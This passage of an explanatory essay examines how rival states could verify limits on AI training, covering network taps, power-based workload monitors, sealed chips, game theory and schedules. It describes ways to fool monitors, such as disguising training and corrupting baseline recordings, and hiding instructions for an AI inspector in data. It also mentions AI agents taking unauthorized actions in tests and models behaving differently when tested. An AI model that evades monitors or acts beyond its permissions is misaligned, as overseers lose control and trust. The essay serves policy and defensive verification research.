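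With either method, the hardest question may be how to respond to a mismatch. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the error looks the same as a lie. If the inspecting country excuses every mismatch as a malfunction, the host has little reason to fear being caught, but treating every mismatch as a violation will soon destroy the agreement through false accusations. Cankaya recommends testing the system long enough to learn which errors are normal, and agreeing in advance on the steps of an investigation.

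### Showing that nothing else ran

Accurate records prove that the declared jobs took place, but the host could have used the same chips for secret training between those jobs. Inspectors would therefore also need to show that the declared jobs took up nearly all the chips' time, which is called compute accounting.

A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the declared inference accounts for 690,000 of them. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, the 30,000 unaccounted-for chip-hours are enough for about 4 × 10²² operations. The host would need almost two years of such gaps to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations. But 24 clusters with the same gap could together exceed the limit in a month, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the whole country.

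A host might also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block every such route, but thinks engineers could hold the leakage below about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to send out. Short messages could still get out, at up to about 125 letters a second, so the limit would do much more to stop the host from removing a secretly trained model than from secretly putting questions to one.

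Power use provides a separate check. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out because power dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's weights.

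Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. Their best disguise made small updates between long stretches of real inference, and software that had not been given examples of it caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a host that used them would need more chips or more time.

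Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The software learned what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between inference and hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. The test used one chip and a small model. If every chip in a cluster of 1,000 produced false alarms at this rate, inspectors would receive about 114 an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips.

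The method also depends on honest recordings of the declared work, which inspectors must make on the host's own chips. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of these recordings could make the monitor completely miss one form of hidden training. The monitor still recognized undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. The sensor is an ordinary laboratory instrument, but inspectors would need close control of each cluster while they made the recordings.

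### Six layers of evidence

Taps and power sensors are two of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. They believe each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement on its own. Using several would make cheating harder, because a host would have to defeat all of them at once.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Keep a reliable log of what each chip does | A rival may not trust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
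| Network taps | Record data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Engineers must develop suitable taps and ways to analyse the records |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Engineers must predict how much power each job should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | The few people who know may be loyal or afraid |
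| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Find violations by spying | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers need relatively little preparation, because they rely on people and on methods that governments already use. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation. If each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 64 per cent when 50 people know and 10 per cent when five do. As AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, a government might need fewer people to run a secret project, which would weaken these layers.

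Experts disagree about security features inside chips. Baker and colleagues think these could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. Cankaya advises the field to give low priority to chips that both rivals would trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the silicon's chemical treatment without altering the visible layout, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect the change. Nuclear verification specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices. In Cankaya's design, the only parts both countries must trust are those without computing logic, such as the glass splitters that copy the light in a cable.

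### How long the parts might take

The table gives published estimates for individual parts. The estimates for changes to chips, circuit boards and built-in software come from a 2026 post on an online forum, based partly on conversations with semiconductor companies.

| Part | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Can start at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
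| Change the chips' built-in software | One to two months | Forum post, 2026 |
| Add a small monitoring processor to the circuit board | A few months | Forum post, 2026 |
| Fit taps and other off-the-shelf equipment to existing clusters | Weeks or months, as a design goal | Cankaya |
| Design and test one type of secure processor to attach to existing chips | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
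| Redesign the AI chip itself | More than two years | Forum post, 2026 |
| Develop most other technical methods | Years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |

These periods begin only when someone funds and staffs the work, so the secure processor that Scher and Thiergart expected to take under two years might not be ready two years after they wrote. The processor would monitor an AI chip from inside a protective case and could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. Their estimate does not include the time needed to fit it to chips around the world.

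The quickest technical change is one of the easiest to defeat because the host controls the software on its own chips. It could replay old readings from an approved job while the chips did something else, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp used an outside sensor. A redesigned chip could offer stronger protection, but by the forum post's estimate, it would reach customers no earlier than 2028, in Nvidia's Feynman generation, even if Nvidia had accepted the design immediately. Countries would still own millions of older chips without that protection.

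Inspectors with counters and cameras could start much sooner, and Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. But governments would have to let more foreign inspectors into their most sensitive buildings. If Coe and Vaynman are right about why arms control is rare, many governments would refuse.

Even a finished verification system may not remain good enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding chips. A country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it breaks the agreement at the start. If it breaks the agreement after two years, it needs less than six months because it has more chips. To deter cheating, monitoring must therefore improve as the pause continues, and it eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties.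 In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

These figures depend on Gan's illustrative assumptions, but they show why engineers should try to make verification cheap as well as reliable. Gan applies the model to Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause the most advanced AI development from 2035 to 2040. Even at half the cost, monitoring in the main example would sustain little more than half of that five-year pause. Gan's costs also exclude the cost of exposing secrets through monitoring.

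Plan A aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Covering 99 per cent of today's 20.2 million frontier chips would also leave out about 200,000. If a single government controlled them all, it could exceed even the higher training limit within five months.

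### What engineers were testing in 2026

Network taps are already common outside AI. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and telephone companies use taps for court-ordered surveillance, but these systems don't have to withstand a hostile government that owns the building.

Engineers at Amodo, a hardware company, are adapting the technology for AI. Amodo describes a pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written in response to the AI employees' joint statement of July 2026. The pilot combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses a statistical method to judge whether two answers are close enough to have come from the same model, so the recomputation doesn't have to reproduce every rounding error.

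Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes the grades in Amodo's progress report on the field. The underlying algorithms have advanced well, but four practical tasks are "not on track": securing the computers that do the recomputation, reporting the results, making sure workers have installed the taps correctly, and protecting and auditing the site. Attack tests on recomputation have not begun. Most of the delay is therefore in turning working methods into equipment a rival could rely on.

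Lucid, a start-up, is trying to close part of this gap in 18 months. It is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, containing 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. A separate team at the institute will try to defeat the equipment by forging power readings, replacing the memory that holds a server's start-up software, sending data by hidden routes and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the attack plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

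To pass, the system must detect any unauthorized movement of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed level. It must also estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent, and Lucid must fix every serious security flaw that the attackers find. A 10 per cent margin is reasonable for a first trial but too loose for a treaty. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a constant error of that size could conceal the work of 10,000 chips, enough to exceed 10²⁴ operations in three days.

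Lucid calls the project "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody yet knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it cannot detect chips that a country has not declared. A successful trial would show that one design had withstood one determined team's attempts to defeat it, a test that most proposals have not passed.

Commercial demand may help pay for some of this work. In May, the AI safety organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for over 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the meeting, reports that current methods look good enough to prove which version of a model is running. Companies want such proof anyway, because it would show whether an employee or intruder had tampered with a model. Many other methods were not ready for large-scale use, and the participants left much of the work on verifying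 training for future research. A treaty that limited training would depend on that less developed work.

Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by 12 of them (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how to turn broad aims into specific claims that inspectors can check, and groups the methods into three kinds, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Neither government would have much reason to accept equipment that only the other side had designed and tested.

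### Where AI saves time and where it does not

AI can already shorten *formal verification*, one of the slowest parts of secure engineering. This means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified in every case the proof covers, whereas ordinary tests check only the cases somebody tried. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after correcting flaws in the code.

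This suits verification equipment well. Cankaya wants the most sensitive parts to be very simple, and describes a similar experimental device that needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code. A separate program can check each finished proof automatically, so American and Chinese engineers could each run their own checkers without having to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

A proof covers only the specific claim being proved. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only if they run one task at a time and their input stays below a set size. A proof about a design also cannot show that the chip inside a particular tap matches that design. Both countries would still have to inspect samples of the hardware, or use separate devices from different suppliers and compare their results.

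AI can also search for weaknesses. According to FAR.AI's account of the workshop, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in early 2026 after it found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Engineers could use such a model to attack a new tap before installing it. A dishonest host could secretly do the same on a copy of the equipment, then use only the attacks that worked every time. AI therefore makes each round of testing faster, but it may also require more rounds.

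Once the equipment is running, AI could review the evidence. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, far too many for human inspectors. Researchers have already built an experimental inspector from Claude that uses a chip's power use, temperature and other readings to judge whether the chip is training or running a model. A host might try to fool such an inspector by hiding instructions for it in the data.

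AI would help much less with manufacturing and installation. Manufacturers already make filters that stop data from leaking through power lines, but only in small numbers and mostly by hand. Engineers have not yet built a hardware-only version of the device that strips hidden messages from network traffic. People also have to connect the taps, check the cables and guard the site afterwards.

There would be about 67,000 groups to equip if all 20.2 million frontier chips stood in groups of 300. If each crew could fit and check one group a day, a hundred crews would need 22 months and a thousand would need about ten weeks. Both governments would have to approve the crew members, who would also need training. The American agency for the INF Treaty could recruit quickly because the armed forces already employed Russian speakers who knew about missiles. Far fewer people are likely to know about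 AI data centres and have the trust of both Washington and Beijing.

Testing by rivals would be slower than testing by a single independent team. Each government would want its own experts to attack the equipment, and whenever one side fixed a flaw, the other would want to check that the fix had not introduced a new one. AI could help both teams prepare, but officials would still want to hear the result from people they trusted. Amodo's model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI version, each country could install its taps and sensors on a small cluster in the other country. The host's engineers would then try to hide a training run from that equipment.

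## Whether binding commitments can replace a track record

Monitoring equipment can show that a state has broken an agreement, but it does not stop the state from doing so. If a state could make itself unable to break its promise, and prove it, its rival would have much less reason to study its past. In theory, such proof can allow players who have never met to cooperate, but governments would find that proof much harder to provide.

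### Why a good record may not help

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, and the stronger one is declining. If they fight now, the declining state gets 0.5 in this and every later period, its rival gets 0.3, and the war destroys the rest. If they stay at peace, the declining state gets 1 now but only 0.2 per period once power has shifted.

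| Later periods | Declining state's total from peace | Its total from war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

With two or more later periods, the declining state does better by fighting. Yet with two, both states would gain if the rising state kept a promise to leave the other 0.4 per period. The declining state would get 1.8 instead of 1.5, and the rising state 1.2 instead of 0.9. But after the shift the rising state could take 0.8 per period, and both know it would.

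Each state knows what the other wants. The declining state is right to place no trust in its rival's promise. Watching the rival for longer would not help, because any record of good behavior would come from the years before the rival could gain by breaking its word.

Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands partly because he could have used them to press for more. Fearon treats the two cases as separate kinds of commitment problem, while Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies both.

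AI chips resemble the islands, since a state that gives them up has less bargaining power in the next negotiation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a country that is about to build superintelligence and whose rival might attack first. Fearon doubts that fear of decline often causes a war on its own, though it can make leaders more willing to risk one.

He also argues that a rising state can benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, if it can do so reliably, because its rival then has less reason to attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting their neighbours make compensating gains.

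### Programs that read each other

Computer science offers a cleaner solution. Suppose two players each choose once whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 points and the other loses 1. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets the players submit computer programs that read each other before acting. The simplest useful program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and cheats if they differ. When both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats, and the player who deviated gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is stable even though the players have no shared past and will never meet again. Tennenholtz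 also proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if all the others tried to punish it.

The simple program is fragile because one extra space makes two texts different. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that two communities that wrote slightly different versions would end up cheating each other. American and Chinese engineers working separately could easily write versions that differ in this way.

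One fix is to compare what the programs do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma (2014)* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages, although each needs a proof about the other before it can act. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs.

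Proofs are hard to find for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than readable rules. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) suggests running the other program instead. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies the response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and the others copy it in turn. A program that always cheats gains 3 only 5 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.15, so cooperating is still better. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers.

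The outcome also depends on what each side does by default when it can't prove what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs a program that cheats unless it can prove the other will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will cheat. It shows that the first program cheats and the second cooperates. A state that presumes its treaty partner is complying until it has proof of a violation runs a similar risk of being cheated.

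Governments and companies can resemble computer programs when they act by published rules. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that even when institutions can see exactly how each other works, some cooperate when one would expect them to cheat, and some cheat when one would expect them to cooperate. Publishing the rules would therefore not be enough, because somebody would still have to work out what they lead to.

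AI could help with the reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 short programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names. Newer models would probably do better, but they would face programs written to mislead them. When models wrote their own programs, the models told to deceive included feints but did not score much higher than their opponents.

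### If a player can swap its program

In Tennenholtz's game, a computer runs the programs that the players submitted. The United States and China have no such computer. Each would show the other a program and then run one on its own machines, and the program it ran might not be the one it had shown.

Suppose each player can replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, when neither player randomizes, the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, so both players cheat. Tests do not solve the problem if a program can tell a test from real use, because it can behave well in the test and cheat afterwards.

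Partial transparency can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs play each other while varying how much each could learn about its opponent. In one version, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent sure it faced a suitable partner. When the available information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every stable outcome was mutual cheating. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency. The threshold would differ for other programs, but the sharp jump suggests that years of work on transparency could bring no visible benefit until the last improvement crosses the threshold.

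### Chips that enforce the rules

States have several possible substitutes for a program that its owner cannot swap. No rivals have yet relied on the first or last substitute in this table, so the removal times for those two are rough judgements.

| Mechanism | Who can check that it is in force | Who can remove it | Time to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that enforce agreed rules | Both states, if both oversee design and production | The state that holds the chips | Months or longer, if the seals hold |
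| Assets in escrow | Both states and the custodian | The custodian or its government | Days |
| Third-party guarantee | Nobody, until a crisis | The guarantor | As long as a decision takes |
| AI agents that refuse violations | The rival, if it can identify the model in use | The state that runs them | Hours or days |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* proposes letting the secure processor described earlier, sealed in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip, block forbidden work as well as monitor it. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If every change needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, neither could lift a limit alone. The chips could even enforce a timetable for raising the stakes, whereas Watson's partners could not bind themselves to one when they were able to renegotiate.

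A stricter design would make each chip stop unless both governments regularly renewed its licence. At the speed assumed in the previous section, a cluster of 100,000 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations on a 30-day licence, a tenth of the higher proposed training limit. A government that broke the agreement could do little more than that before its chips stopped. But either government could also refuse to renew licences during a quarrel over Taiwan, shutting down chips that the other's hospitals and banks were using lawfully. Shortening the licences would limit cheating further but would also make this kind of blackmail easier.

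Both governments would need to know that the processor in the case was the one they had agreed on. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adapting an existing design, creating a new one together, or having each side supply its own processor, with the chip locking if the two gave different results. A suspicious government has reason to prefer a new design or two processors, because people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the cost of a chip. Both governments would still have to trust the case, which is harder to prove secure than software.

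They also propose guards from both sides at the factories, random allocation of finished chips to customers, and thorough tests on perhaps one chip in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 tampered chips the chance would be under 10 per cent, and with a single chip 0.1 per cent. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but hardly at all against the theft of a powerful model, for which one chip may be enough.

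A government that seized the chips could not free them from the processor's control if opening the case destroyed them. But it could build new chips without the processor. If it made 50,000 a month, it would have 100,000 after two months, and these could pass 10²⁷ operations in another nine and a half months. It could pass the stricter limit of 10²⁴ in just over a week, though a single run of that size would benefit it much less. Old chips without the processor would shorten both times, so the parties would have to register and watch those as well.

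How well the seals would hold is uncertain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### Deposits and guarantors

States can also give another party something valuable to hold. In January 1981 Iran and the United States used escrow to end the crisis over American hostages in Tehran, so that neither had to act first and trust the other to follow. The United States moved almost $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England controlled by Algeria's central bank. Algeria authorized the money's release once the 52 hostages had left Iran.

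Escrow worked less well for the long-term part of the settlement. Iran agreed to keep at least $500 million in another account to pay American claims. It later let the balance fall below that level, and in 2000 the tribunal handling the claims ruled that it had broken this obligation. Unlike a one-day exchange, which needs only an honest custodian, an obligation that lasts for decades also depends on the government continuing to pay.

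In an AI agreement, a deposit would increase the penalty for cheating. In the earlier example where the gain was twice the penalty, a deposit worth three times the original penalty would cut the detection probability needed for deterrence from two-thirds to one-third. The custodian would still need evidence of a violation, so escrow cannot replace verification. If a government believes that winning the AI race would permanently decide the rivalry in its favor, there may be no deposit large enough to deter it.

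Finding a custodian would be difficult too. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Beijing would expect them to do the same to a deposit in New York or Brussels. The two countries could instead leave chips with a neutral state, as a modern form of the compensation Fearon describes. That state would need to withstand pressure from both.

A guarantor is a third party that promises to punish whichever side breaks an agreement. Fearon compares rivals without a guarantor to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate later. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed the Franco-German border and the demilitarized Rhineland beside it. When German troops marched into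 the Rhineland in March 1936, neither guarantor used force.

No country is strong enough to enforce an agreement between the United States and China. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could threaten to cut off whichever side cheated. But Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands depend on American protection, so Beijing would doubt that they would carry out the threat against Washington.

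### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government except when an instruction would violate a chosen treaty. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests this might matter because a state acts only through its agents, so others will hesitate to sign an agreement with a state that cannot show that its agents will carry it out. If AI systems do much of a government's work, a rival must also judge how willing those systems are to break the law.

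The proposal could also protect secrets. Under an ordinary treaty, a rival might ask to see what orders a government gave its military or intelligence agents. If the agents themselves refused illegal orders, the rival would need to examine only the agents. But the agents would also have to interpret the treaty, and the two countries' agents might read a vague clause differently. *Treaty-Following AI* considers using the standard international rules of interpretation or setting up a special body to settle disputes.

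Building reliable agents of this kind may be hard. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it was probably feasible with the AI systems of the time, given a few years of research, but that it could be extremely difficult with more capable ones. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that agents took 19 unauthorized actions in controlled tests. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were trying to keep their models under control.

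Checking a rival's agents would be harder still. Secure hardware could show that the model in use is the one inspectors tested. But Dong notes that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test. Duclaux and colleagues also describe this last weakness.

A government could also keep an unrestricted model for the few jobs that break the treaty, or train a copy not to refuse them. Either would be much quicker than building new chips. The commitment would last longer if the chips ran only models that both sides had approved. Removing the refusals would then require defeating the chips' controls first, so the AI system itself would do little to bind the government.

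### Moving trust from states to mechanisms

The best argument for these devices is that engineers can attack a sealed chip whenever they like, whereas a state may have to wait decades for its rival to face enough real temptations. If about 3,000 independent attacks all failed, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attack in a thousand works. Ten teams each making ten attempts a day would finish in a month. The result would still hold after a change of leader, and it would bear on Fearon's problem, which even a perfect record of good behaviour does not help to solve.

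Dong therefore wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to build the technical machinery now, while trust is scarce, so that governments need less trust to cooperate. He disagrees with the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards.

The strongest objection is that a sovereign state controls everything on its territory. It can expel the inspectors, seize the data centres, order its companies to replace the models and have its best engineers try to break the seals. Its rival must now judge whether it could cheat rather than whether it wants to, and that requires a track record for the mechanism. The 3,000 attacks are also less reassuring than they seem, because they are not independent if the teams all think alike, and one undiscovered flaw could compromise every chip at once. A government that found such a flaw during joint tests would have good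 reason to hide it until the flaw was useful, just as an opportunist cooperates until the stakes are high.

Aarne and Petrie's proposal to give outside researchers randomly chosen chips to attack would help, because a government could not count on all the researchers to keep its secret. But it would not reveal what a state's own laboratories had found. Confidence in the seals would have to grow partly through years in which capable attackers had strong reasons to break them and apparently failed.

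The objection shows that no device can bind a great power permanently, but an agreement may work without permanence if removing the device takes longer than the rival needs to notice and respond. Suppose breaking out takes eleven and a half months, as in the example of the new chips, and the rival needs six months to restart its own programme. It would have six weeks to spare if it noticed after four months, but would be too late if it noticed after six. A declining state with enough warning does not have to act now out of fear of what it will face later, provided it has a response it would be willing to use.

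How much notice a state gets when its rival abandons a commitment depends on inspectors as well as on technical controls. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The host could still expel the inspectors, but its rival would know the same day. If the first controls were weak, the host might need only a few weeks to defeat them.

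## Which delays can be shortened and which cannot

Sealed chips and law-abiding AI agents could make a promise harder to break, but engineers would still have to build them, and each government would still want to see how the other behaved once they were in use. AI can speed up some of these steps far more than others. How many years it saves depends on which steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

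### A ten-year programme on one schedule

Suppose the United States and China decide to build a full system for verifying limits on AI development. Assume, for illustration, that without help from AI they would need four years for analysis and software, three for making and installing hardware, and three of observed practice, in which inspectors use the system and each government watches how the other responds. If each step has to wait for the one before, the programme takes ten years.

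Suppose AI speeds up the analysis and software work tenfold, because it can write code, look for flaws and prove that programs meet their specifications. It speeds up the hardware work only 1.5 times, since factories and installation crews still do most of it, and it does not speed up the practice at all. The analysis and software then take 0.4 years and the hardware two, so the programme takes 5.4 years. If AI could do the analysis and software instantly, the programme would still take five years.

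The remaining years are mostly *serial time*, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. Extra workers or faster computers cannot shorten it. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that some verification research needs "substantial serial time" and so must begin early.

However, the order of the steps can change. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras before factories have made any advanced equipment. If practice starts with these simple inspections as soon as the analysis is done, it runs alongside the two years of hardware work, and the programme takes 3.4 years.

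| Schedule | Analysis and software | Hardware | Practice | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, one step after another | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Without AI, practice alongside hardware | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| With AI, one step after another | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 5.4 |
| With instant analysis, one step after another | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| With AI, practice alongside hardware | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 |

Once AI has shortened the analysis, overlap saves two years, while making the analysis instant saves less than five months. After that, faster hardware saves no more time, because the governments are waiting for the practice to finish. They can get below 3.4 years only by starting the practice sooner or needing less of it.

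Overlap saves time only if the governments can learn what they need to know about the finished system from simple inspections. Inspectors do not learn how to interpret a mismatch from a network tap by counting chips. If one of the three years of practice must use the finished equipment, the total is still 3.4 years. If two must, it rises to 4.4, and if all three must, it returns to 5.4. The two governments therefore have good reason to use the same inspectors, reporting forms and dispute procedure from the beginning.

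Rival states also need offices that can admit inspectors and act on what they find. Asia Society expects building a US-China arrangement to take at least one to two years, partly because of an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing advanced models, but it cannot block a release and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The Treasury leads the talks but has a small staff and little background in AI. Beijing has no clearly empowered body for judging the risks of frontier models. If no office could admit inspectors for the first 18 months, practice would end after 4.5 years, even though the hardware would be ready after 2.4 years.

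All these totals start from the day both governments want the system. During most of the Cold War, at least one government did not want it, and the table does not include the time spent waiting for that to change.

### Why practice may need years

The three years of practice affect the total most and are the hardest figure to justify. Real temptations to cheat would make a clean record informative, but nobody can schedule them, and concessions that require sacrifice can create only some of them.

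Officials also need to see how the other side handles ambiguous findings. In the 1990s, inspectors in South Africa unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives. They traced it to cross-contamination at a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. A suspicious government would want to see its rival help resolve several puzzles like this before relying on the rival's explanations. If such findings arise twice a year and the government wants to see six settled, it will wait three years on average. Because this wait depends more on the number of cases than on the time elapsed, inspecting twice as many sites might halve it. Officials can rehearse with invented disputes, but they won't learn how the other side behaves when something is at stake.

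Engineers can use AI to try thousands of attacks on the equipment in a month, but they cannot test a seal today against the AI models of 2028. Equipment that withstands this year's attacks will later face stronger ones, and each government's sceptics will want to repeat the tests.

AI progress can also make a record out of date before it is complete. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a technical advance changes the gain from cheating so much that earlier behaviour no longer counts as evidence. The chance of three years without such an advance is then 34 per cent. If the governments restart the count after each advance, they will wait 6.4 years on average for three uninterrupted years.

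An agreement may also end before the governments have had enough practice. In the main example of Gan's model, the pause lasts less than two years, although a faster response to cheating would extend it. Two governments that wanted three years of practice would be wise to do much of it before a pause, under looser limits that neither was eager to leave.

### A pact designed for a world without trust

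Rivals may be able to skip part of the wait if their agreement does not depend on each other's intentions. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School argues that the first workable AI safety pact "should be designed for a world without trust". Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

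Under Wagman's proposal, the two countries would only have to name the catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves and evade human control, and agree on early warning signs. They would not have to negotiate how fast AI should advance, or agree about privacy, censorship or military use. The warning signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached that capability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

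Wagman relies on deterrence, which lets a government do without years of evidence about its rival's character. The government must still be confident that the monitoring works and that a penalty would follow a violation. Deterrence also becomes difficult when the gain from cheating is large relative to the penalty. If the gain is nine times the penalty, monitoring must catch more than 90 per cent of violations, and if it is 99 times the penalty, more than 99 per cent.

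The brakes would also apply when the temptation to ignore them was strongest, because a valuable capability would be close. Setting low thresholds for some warning signs would help, since the governments could then see several small brakes work before they depended on a large one. But a foreign monitor could not observe all the signs equally well. Power sensors can reveal heavy chip use, while only people inside a company know how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies. Wagman thinks this could form part of a verification system, but that Washington could not learn from it alone whether Beijing was complying.

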